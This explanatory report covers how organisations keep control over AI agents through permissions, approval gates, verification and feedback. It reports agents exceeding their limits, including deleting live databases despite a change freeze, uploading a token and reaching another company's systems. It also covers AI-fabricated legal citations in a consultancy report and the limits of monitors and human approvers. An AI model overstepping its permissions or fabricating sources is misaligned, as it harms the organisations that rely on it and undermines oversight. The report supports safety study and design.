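# Control, verification and feedback: how organisations keep human authority over AI systems

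## What control, verification and feedback mean

Human authority over an AI system is the power of people in an organisation to decide what the system does and what happens to its output. The issue arises when a company, hospital or public office gives a task to software whose output nobody wrote in advance, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or a payment. Authority is harder to keep over agents, which are AI systems that use tools to run code, send messages or move money, because an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. People exercise this authority through control, verification and feedback, which are easiest to tell apart by when each one happens.

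Control is authority over what the system may do, exercised before or during an action through limits, approvals, interruptions and stops. Verification means that someone checks a finished output against a standard before anyone relies on it. Feedback consists of corrections, ratings or instructions meant to change how the system behaves in later cases.

### One payment, three forms

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. An invoice for £8,400 arrives from a packaging firm, and the agent reads it, finds the matching order and drafts a bank transfer. The manufacturer lets the agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, and a person must approve any payment above £5,000. Those limits are forms of control, and so is the button that lets the finance team halt all transfers. The point where the agent must wait for a person's approval is called an approval gate.

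Verification takes place before the money is sent, when a clerk checks the draft against the purchase order, the delivery note and the account number that the supplier confirmed by telephone when it first registered. That account number is an outside reference, meaning information that doesn't come from the system's own output or records. The clerk sees that the agent has added tax to a total that already included it, and corrects the figure. Someone in finance then provides feedback by adding a line about tax-inclusive totals to the agent's standing instructions. The new line doesn't affect the £8,400, but the agent should handle next month's invoice correctly.

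Control, verification and feedback cannot replace one another. The £5,000 limit would let through a £4,000 invoice for goods that never arrived. The clerk's comparison would prevent that payment if it happened before the transfer and the clerk's finding could stop the transfer. The new instruction may prevent many later errors, but the agent may not follow it, so further checks are needed to find out whether it does.

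Reviews differ in whether they happen before or after an output takes effect, however long the output is delayed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) treats the review of a batch before its release like live monitoring, because the reviewer can still change the result. A review of payments that have already been made can only change how later ones are handled.

In many firms, the clerk who compares the documents also presses the button that releases the money. One click then records both a finding (the draft matches the order) and a consent (the money may go), but one can easily occur without the other. A clerk may spot an error but have no power to stop the payment, or may release the payment without opening the invoice. In the second case, the approval log looks the same as it would after a careful check.

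*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, warns that an approval step may only record a click that could not have changed the action. It recommends tracing a proposed action to its lasting effect, checking whether a refusal blocks every path and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit because its gate stopped enforcing anything when a required program file was missing.

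For high-stakes decisions, an organisation can bring in a second person. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) provides for more than one person to oversee decisions such as the withdrawal of funds independently. (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.) At the manufacturer, one person could check the draft while another approves or blocks it, though the second then has to learn what the first found.

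### In the loop, on the loop

Practitioners more often talk about a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common version, in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These terms describe how closely each person follows the work, but not whether the person in the loop compares the output with anything, or whether anything they notice changes how the system later behaves.

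In practice, people use "human in the loop" even more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three uses that have since merged. In aviation the human prevented unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplied training material. Baum and Laux give two examples of a human in the loop from computer science: an annotator who labels the training cases a learning system is least sure about, and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The annotator gives feedback, while the manager holds a form of control.

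*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) combines the forms. It describes human-in-the-loop as real-time feedback that guides or corrects outputs, such as when a researcher approves, modifies or rejects a recommendation. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, as quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define the same term as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". This definition requires only that a person be able to intervene, so someone who could step in every time but need not is in the loop under the guidelines and on the loop under Baum and Laux's definitions.

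A single label for human oversight will rarely fit a whole organisation. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant's organisation used autonomous agents to analyse and modernise old software, while people kept firm control of high-stakes architectural decisions. Another let language models review code written by other language models, and also left architecture to people. Both organisations could truthfully say that they keep a human in the loop, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from that about how they divide work between people and AI.

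### Oversight and control

Legislators prefer the term "human oversight", which is broader than any of the three forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition developed at a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Under this definition, oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, often across several parts of an organisation, monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. They are effective to the extent that they make harms less likely and less severe.

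Their list of interventions runs from correcting one output or halting a process to retraining or redesigning the system, so the definition covers control, verification and feedback. Gaube and colleagues separate them partly by layer. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient works in real time. A designer who watches the system's accuracy drift over many patients and eventually retrains it works at the systemic layer. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The definition's great merit is that it requires an effect, since a person who is present but changes nothing has not reduced any harm.

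Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently. They reserve "control" for measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for governance or review after the fact, which detects failures, repairs them or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. On their account, preventing harm through oversight always depends on some control. For example, an alarm that flags a strange payment can't prevent a loss if the person it alerts has no means to stop the transfer.

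The distinction helps prevent people from mistaking an audit for a way to stop a system, but it does not hold everywhere. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which people watch in real time and intervene, and this is hard to tell from control. They give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector. The inspector oversees the system from outside if its boundary includes only the machines, but is a human in the loop if it includes the whole line. A clerk who checks drafted payments is in the same position. Treating verification as a separate form avoids this problem, because the clerk's check comes after the draft and before the transfer wherever the boundary lies.

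### Who really decides

Under any of these labels, the person with the written right to decide may decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Suppose a finance manager has to sign every payment that the agent drafts, and signs three hundred drafts in the one hour available. The manager has the formal authority to refuse any payment, but the agent's drafts determine where the money goes.

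Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a sensible manager ends up there. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and better odds cost each of them more effort. An informed superior picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, for fear of choosing something worse, and receives *αB* on average, where *α* (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well the subordinate's preferred project serves her. Her expected payoff is

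*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own effort to learn. Put *E* at 0.1 and *e* at 0.9, and the subordinate's proposals settle 81% of the decisions even though the superior holds every formal right. If *α* is 0.9, she still gets about 0.83*B* before the cost of effort. If *α* is 0.5, she gets about 0.5*B*. Overload and urgency both push *E* down, and with it her real authority.

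Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the idea to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The AI system probably deserves less trust than this analogy suggests. In the 1997 model, an uninformed subordinate admits ignorance and recommends doing nothing, which is partly why approving a recommendation unread is a reasonable risk. Language models do not reliably admit ignorance, and Mitchell and colleagues list fabricated content presented as fact among the problems a reviewer has to catch.

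Managers can also deter or prevent staff from using a formal right to override a system. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it by choosing a different category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

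### Does an approver oversee?

Specialists disagree about whether a person who must approve every output oversees the system or is only a step in it. Baum and Laux take the second view, and they rest it on cause. If the process cannot produce an effective output without the person, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the process runs by default and the person can prevent or change the result, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. An older scale of automation levels places a computer that acts once a human approves directly below one that gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this as one more increment, whereas for Baum and Laux the human's role changes in kind. (In the terms used here, both the gate and the switch are control.)

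By their definition, an overseer is someone prepared and placed to monitor the process and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. The overseer therefore stands outside the process. Someone who has to act for the process to run is part of it, and may lose the critical distance that oversight needs. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt this account and conclude that a checkpoint passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Manheim and Homewood are nearly as critical of giving someone the job of approving a predetermined decision, which they say gives an automated process a "veneer" of oversight.

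The case for the approver starts from the 2019 EU guidelines, which, according to *Human Agency and Oversight*, list human-in-the-loop as one way for an organisation to achieve oversight. The EDPS says real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind, because the operator can still review the system's behaviour and intervene before an output takes effect. An approver has that chance every time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest arrangement and the slowest, but acknowledges that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Requiring approval is also the safer default for a payment, because if the manager is off sick, the payment is not made, whereas with a veto window it goes through.

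Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. Where that is unavoidable, they suggest adding a second, independent overseer at a higher level, or a display that compares the person's judgment with an independent benchmark. The EDPS, for its part, concedes that when an operator accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated. Baum and Laux also present their taxonomy as a proposal for clearer usage, so an organisation can heed their warning without adopting their terms.

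*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a more practical test, under which approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. The finance manager who has an hour to review three hundred drafts fails this test for lack of time alone, even without the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe in people who face one prompt after another. The same manager at the same gate would pass with ten drafts, the delivery notes and the freedom to refuse.

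### What a laboratory can change and what a deployer can

The manufacturer is a deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. A laboratory, the vendor, usually built the underlying model, and the two can change different parts of the system. Park describes three levels. The vendor sets the model's values and limits through training, the deployer configures prompts and workflows, and individual users phrase requests and judge the answers. The deployer can work on the second and third levels but cannot loosen the first.

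Park puts a measure on how tightly the first level binds. Suppose a model recommends option B with probability *p* under neutral wording. Local instructions can move that probability only so far, and Park measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Bringing B down to even odds requires a distance of

½ ln(0.5/*p*) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − *p*)).

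That comes to 0.51 when *p* is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999, so a deployer may be unable to reverse a strong vendor default. Park tested 20 two-option decisions on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to its maker's chosen values. Alignment made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. GPT and Claude were at least as rigid, but that evidence is indirect because there were no pre-alignment versions to compare. The decisions concerned matters such as physical safety and honesty, so a rule about tax-inclusive invoices should meet far less resistance.

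The two organisations differ most in feedback. A laboratory can retrain the model on the corrections it collects, whereas a deployer has to use other means, such as writing new instructions or reporting to the vendor, and its corrections may never reach the model. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students over three months. Each tutor was to comment on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, so the team used them to update the model only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

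Deployers that run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computers have more power than this because they can retrain it. Park leaves such cases out of the experiments. The laboratory that released the model loses power because, as Manheim and Homewood point out, it will generally have no oversight of what others deploy, and they can remove the model's built-in controls by further training.

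The people who hold these powers are not always the ones held responsible. Grote, Parker and Crowston argue in *Taming Artificial Intelligence* that risks grow when people answer for outcomes they can neither understand nor influence, or when those with influence answer to nobody. The packaging firm will complain to the manufacturer about a wrong payment, regardless of who trained the model. To prevent or catch such errors, the manufacturer has its approved list, its £5,000 limit, the clerk's comparison and the agent's standing instructions.

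## Listing the system's actions and the errors each could make

The manufacturer's £5,000 limit and its clerk's comparison suit one action, paying an invoice. To place limits and checks across a whole deployment, an organisation first needs a list of everything the system can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from the tools an agent can use and its permissions on them. The job description is a poor starting point because it covers only what the system is supposed to do. An agent that "handles refunds" may be able to read orders, send money, email customers and edit their addresses, and each of these belongs on the list. Some agents operate a computer and browser and can do almost anything a person could do with them. Nobody can finish a list for such an agent, which is a good reason to narrow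 its access first.

### What to record for each action

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to settle 10,000 refund claims a month. The agent reads the customer's message and order history, then pays or refuses. Before the money goes out, staff can check a settlement against the warehouse's log of returned goods, which the agent cannot read. The retailer lists small and large claims separately.

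| | Small claims | Large claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per month | 9,900 | 100 |
| Share settled wrongly | 2% | 5% |
| Average loss per error | $50 | $2,000 |
| Cost of one check | $1.50 | $5 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch (the detection rate) | 70% | 70% |

A fault does more damage the more claims the agent settles before anyone notices. This agent settles about 330 claims a day, so a fault that staff discover after three days could have affected about a thousand. The loss column should also cover harm other than misspent refunds. IMDA asks deployers to consider whether an agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, and a leaked customer file could cost the retailer far more than a wrong refund.

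Another entry records whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. A refund is closer to the email, since the retailer can ask for the money back but may not get it.

An error rate is more useful when the list also shows whether the errors share a cause. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) analysed 900 records of agents at work and found four patterns of failure that recurred across model families. Two of these were guessing a database's layout instead of inspecting it, and replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative. A refund agent that did the second might refund a similar order whenever the order number was missing. Its monthly error rate could still be 2%, but one correction might remove most of the errors.

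A shared cause can also produce many losses at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines an Australian system for enforcing job seekers' obligations. The software was not updated when the law changed, so the system may have cancelled people's income support unlawfully. This was ordinary automation, but an AI agent working from an outdated refund policy would fail in the same way.

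Agents can also fail without any error message, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. The list should therefore put each error under the action where it begins. For example, a misread order number belongs under "read the order", even if the first sign of it is a complaint about the payment.

A check mostly requires a reviewer's time to find and read the evidence. Before estimating any of this, the retailer has to settle what counts as a wrong refund. If its policy doesn't cover parcels that arrive late, two careful reviewers will count different errors.

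### Can a reviewer tell a wrong output from a right one?

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by the scope and reversibility of the harm, the agent's autonomy, and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. The ratings are illustrative, not measured. Detectability probably deserves the most weight when an organisation plans its checks, because a reviewer who cannot tell a wrong output from a right one adds cost and delay and catches errors only by luck.

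Suppose two customers with matching order histories send identical messages saying they have returned the same model of coat, but only one of them has. A reviewer who reads only what the agent read has to treat both claims alike, and will be wrong about one of them. A reviewer who also checks the warehouse log can see which customer returned the coat.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. If two runs of a system leave exactly the same internal record but only one stays true to the goal that people set, a monitor that reads only the record will give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. An organisation therefore gains nothing on cases like the two coats by having a second AI model review the first one's work from the same files, however capable the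 second model is.

An agent may also be unable to tell that it has acted on the wrong target. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that must update one service but can reach it only through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service, the agent could receive exactly the same responses as it would from the correct one. Only authenticated information about the target's identity would reveal the mistake.

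This result applies only where such lookalike cases can occur, which the organisation has to establish for its own deployment. It rules out perfect certification but not useful detection. The clerk at the manufacturer could spot the double-counted tax from the invoice, and a reviewer who knows which kinds of claim tend to be false can catch many of them without being certain of any. The proof does not require the checker to be human. If the retailer let a program compare every claim with the warehouse log, the program would have the missing information. Li and colleagues separately argue that people are necessary for setting and revising the goal. For each kind of error, then, the list should name the outside reference that would expose it and who can consult it.

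### The invented court quotation

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the same system for enforcing job seekers' obligations. The report quoted a federal judge, "Justice Davis", on who must prove that a welfare debt is owed, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the Amato case. *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025), a set of emails and files that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations disclosed under freedom-of-information law, includes a journalist's query telling the department that the quotation did not exist. The court's order contained no such words and no paragraph 25 or 26, and the citation belonged to an unrelated migration case.

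Someone reading only the report could hardly have known that the quotation wasn't genuine, because the passage had a case name, paragraph numbers and a plausible legal principle. The text misspelled the judge's name, which a footnote correctly gave as Davies, but a misspelling can just as easily accompany a genuine quotation.

An official had checked the draft before publication and sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting faults, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The official evidently tried the links, which is a check against the outside world, but the report also cited invented books that had no links to try. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, the University of Sydney researcher Chris Rudge discovered the errors through one of these books. It was attributed to a law professor he knew of, but he had never heard of it and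 its subject was outside her field. This check depended on one expert's knowledge of the literature, which the department could not have relied on in advance.

Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance that staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format citations. The firm had trained them to review all outputs against source materials, and in their review they corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte's chief executive later apologised on behalf of the firm and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Checking the quotation properly would have taken very little effort, since anyone who opened the court order could have seen that the cited paragraphs weren't there.

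Checking the rest took more work, and the department's files include a table that goes through well over a hundred notes one by one. Many entries record only that the checker could not find a work, which does not prove that the work doesn't exist. The table also marks one article as accurate under two different journals, so the checkers probably missed an error. Further correspondence, in *Documents released under FOI* (2025), shows that the department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. The department published a corrected report in October, and its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another corrected version replaced it in February 2026.

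### A taxonomy of tasks

Li and colleagues sort tasks by the oversight they need. They grade each stage of a task high, medium or low on four dimensions: how fully someone can verify the output, how long or irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how accountable someone must be for the result. They group typical combinations of these grades into five classes.

| Class | Examples | Where outside information or human judgment enters |
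|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, settlement reconciliation | People review the specification and the checking program at the design stage |
| Statistically auditable | Recommendations, content triage | Staff audit samples and monitor continuously |
| Long-chain and open-ended | Long-running agents, autonomous driving | Checks come at intervals and before irreversible actions, with automatic safeguards |
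| Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals | An authorised person or institution sets and revises the goal |
| Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, judicial decisions | An answerable person signs where the rules require it |

The classes become unclear for the refund claims. Small claims are mechanically verifiable if a program can compare every claim with the warehouse log, but statistically auditable if staff can look up only a sample. The class therefore depends on which checks the retailer has, but the retailer wanted to use the class to choose its checks.

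The second dimension also combines length and reversibility, which call for different treatment. Under the paper's definitions, a single major irreversible payment scores high, and so does a long series of coding steps inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm. The payment needs a check before it happens, while the coding run needs checkpoints spaced according to how reliable each step is. A deployer would do better to record length and reversibility in separate columns.

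Li and colleagues acknowledge that one task can belong to several classes and that the grades are qualitative judgments. They report no test of whether two people would grade the same task alike. The taxonomy is too loose to assign an action to one form of oversight, and it does not account for the number of actions or the resources needed to check them, so it is best used as a set of questions. Its last two classes are useful reminders to ask who may change the goal and whether someone must sign, which a table of losses and error rates would not show.

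Dayos, an automation company in an IMDA case study, used a simpler scheme for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored every type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The scheme is easier to use than the five classes because the scores lead directly to a decision, but IMDA gives no error rates to show how well it works.

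### How the list goes wrong

Even a simple scheme depends on how the organisation classifies actions. Dayos puts "access requests" among the fully reversible actions and "permission modifications" among those the agent must not take. But granting access usually changes someone's permissions, and withdrawing it later does not take back what the person has already read or copied.

Completing a citation can mean supplying a missing fact, and shortening a legal summary can change what it says a court held. Deloitte used AI for both and described them as "publishing related tasks", a label that would lead a reviewer to expect errors in punctuation and formatting. Both tasks needed a check against the sources, whereas putting a finished citation into house style mainly needs a style guide.

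In the refund case, a single row for all claims would show an error rate of 2.03% and an average loss per error of about $98, figures that describe neither the small claims nor the large ones. A sensible rule is to split a row only when its cases differ enough in loss, reversibility or outside reference to need different treatment.

Error rates taken from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can also mislead. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a benchmark measures a particular model with particular surrounding software, budget and tasks. It typically misses changes in the mix of cases, the effect of live permissions, and incidents that emerge over time. They also note that an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it has to succeed on every repeated attempt. A vendor's figure of 98% accuracy is therefore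 a poor guide to how often the retailer's agent will misjudge customers.

The retailer can measure its own error rate by drawing claims at random and comparing each with the warehouse log. Small samples give imprecise estimates. Four errors in 200 small claims give an estimate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. With five errors in 100 large claims, a whole month's supply, it could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The people measuring the rate also need to be more thorough than the usual reviewers, because reviewers who catch 70% of errors would, on average, report a true rate of 2% as 1.4%.

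The most harmful action to leave off the list may be an irreversible step inside a routine task. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, an agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It deleted the company's live database and the attached backups with one command to Railway, its hosting provider.

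Abdelwahab explains how this was possible in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a stored credential, with the widest permissions available. Someone deleting the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. A Railway employee gave another customer the same explanation for a deletion on 13 April in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

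A list that said "delete storage: reversible for 48 hours" would have been correct for PocketOS's staff but wrong for its agent. The entry on reversibility has to describe the method the agent will actually use, with the credentials it can find. The retailer should also break "settle a claim" into reading the order, deciding, paying and emailing the customer. Staff can change the decision until the agent pays or sends the email.

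## Controlling what the system may do

Once the retailer has listed the agent's possible actions, it can decide which ones the agent may take alone. It has five controls for this. It can set permissions and spending limits before the agent starts. A person can then approve the agent's plan or approve each action, and anyone watching can interrupt the agent or shut it down.

| Instrument | What the person sees | Delay | Errors it can prevent |
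|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and spending limits | Nothing, unless the agent reaches a limit | Almost none per action, but time to set up | Anything outside the limits, whatever the cause |
| Approval of a plan | The intended steps, before any of them runs | One wait per task | A misread request, a poor approach, work nobody asked for |
| Approval of single actions | One command or payment at a time | One wait per action | A harmful step that the approver recognises |
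| Interruption | The agent's work as it runs | None until someone steps in | The later steps of an error that unfolds slowly |
| Full stop | An alert or a complaint | All work halts, good and bad | Whatever would have followed the stop |

### Permissions and spending limits

A limit works even when nobody is monitoring the system. If the refund agent's account cannot pay out more than $200 on a claim, the limit holds whether the agent misread an order number, applied last year's policy or accepted a false story. Suppose $200 is also the line between the retailer's small and large claims. The limit then sends all 100 large claims to staff each month. This prevents about $10,000 of expected losses from the agent's errors (five errors at $2,000 each), though staff will also make some mistakes. The limit does not prevent the 198 wrong small refunds, which cost another $9,900.

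A limit on each payment also does not limit the total, because a fault can repeat a permitted refund hundreds of times a day, so the retailer needs a daily limit too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that the lack of limits on the cumulative effect of permitted actions is one of the two main gaps in current practice.

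They also recommend checking authority at every tool call, when the agent tries to pay, write or send something. The check determines whether that action falls within what a person delegated. The alternative is to give the agent a broad credential at the outset and accept whatever it does with it, as happened at PocketOS.

Restricting an AI system's permissions is a more reliable control than giving it written instructions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and runs code. By Lemkin's account, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, and the agent deleted his live database anyway. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

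Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists similar incidents inside the company. Claude Code, its coding agent, deleted shared branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help and went further than the user intended. Better-worded instructions might have prevented any one of them, but withholding write access to shared branches and live databases would have prevented two of them whatever the wording.

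Tight permissions slow an agent little while it works, but they can take a lot of time and work to set up. After agents in an internal OpenAI test reached another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI restructured its research environments. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI reported that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research at great cost.

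Limits on an AI system often irritate staff, who respond by loosening them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any code in a particular programming language, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. A retailer that lets staff edit its agent's permissions should expect some loosening too.

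### Approving a plan

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic. The 39% suggests that people consider plans before approving them. It doesn't show how often they catch flawed ones, since someone may reject a sound plan to add a requirement or because they prefer another approach. Most single requests are probably routine commands with nothing to object to.

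The errors people most often step in to correct also tend to be visible in a plan. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These are self-reports from people who chose to take part, but they suggest that reviewing a plan once, early on, could prevent many later corrections.

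An agent's plan only predicts what will happen. In one test case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool. The agent runs the tool as asked, but the tool also overwrites a source file. In another, a routine database update also drops three tables. No one could have spotted either problem from the plan. Agents also change course when a step fails, so the approver needs to specify which departures from the plan require fresh approval.

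Plan approval suits one-off jobs rather than ordinary refunds, which follow the same few steps every time. For example, the retailer might need to correct 2,000 past refunds after finding a mistake in its policy. The plan would list the orders, the total cost and the email to customers, and a manager could spend half an hour reviewing it. The retailer can then turn the approved plan into a permission that lets the agent pay only those 2,000 customers, up to that total.

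### Approving single actions

Requiring human approval for every action could in principle stop any harmful step, but whether it does depends on the person reading the approval prompt. Anthropic published the largest test of this in August 2026.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

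Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. Adding a tester after the automated check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, which is below their overall rate. The numbers are small, but they do not support the hope that a person clicking through prompts will catch what the automated check misses.

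About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who raced through more prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on, when they had little time to tire.

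There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure would hold elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let the agent run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Someone guarding their employer's customer records would probably refuse more often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them more likely to refuse. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. It is harder to attribute the whole gap to these problems, because the testers would have had to refuse more than six times as many commands to match auto mode.

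Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

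These figures come from real work and are consistent with the experiment, but they add little support to its findings. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have slightly more serious harm per session overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those doing the riskiest work may have kept manual approval because of the risk.

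Wu and colleagues provide evidence from outside the company. In their survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. Careful review of finished code evidently doesn't carry over to approving actions.

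Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. A training course on AI risks therefore looks like a weak remedy for approval fatigue, although these findings don't show that awareness causes carelessness.

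#### When a high approval rate is a problem

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions. That figure alone doesn't show whether they review the requests carefully, because a perfect approver would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends also checking how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject a proposal, whether the prompt shows the consequences, and how good the reviews in a sample were. If the approvals are a formality, the organisation should treat the agent as more autonomous than its policy states.

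A more informative approval prompt may help. Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what would change, were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without reading them. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment and reports what it changed. For the routine database update, the report showed that three tables were missing and the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The reports were 99% smaller than the raw records. A model acting as the approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without the reports, but a person would need longer.

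The equivalent prompt for the refund agent would show "Refund $1,950 for order 8841; the warehouse has no record of a return" instead of a line of code. At 30 seconds each, approving all 10,000 claims would take 83 hours a month, and the approver would soon click without reading. Approving only the 100 large claims would take 50 minutes a month, or about five prompts each working day, which a person could plausibly keep reading.

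### How an automated approver works

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, fixed rules allow most actions without sending them to a model for approval. These are tools that only read or search, and edits inside the project's folder, which the user can undo. A classifier model decides whether to allow or block every other action, including shell commands and web requests.

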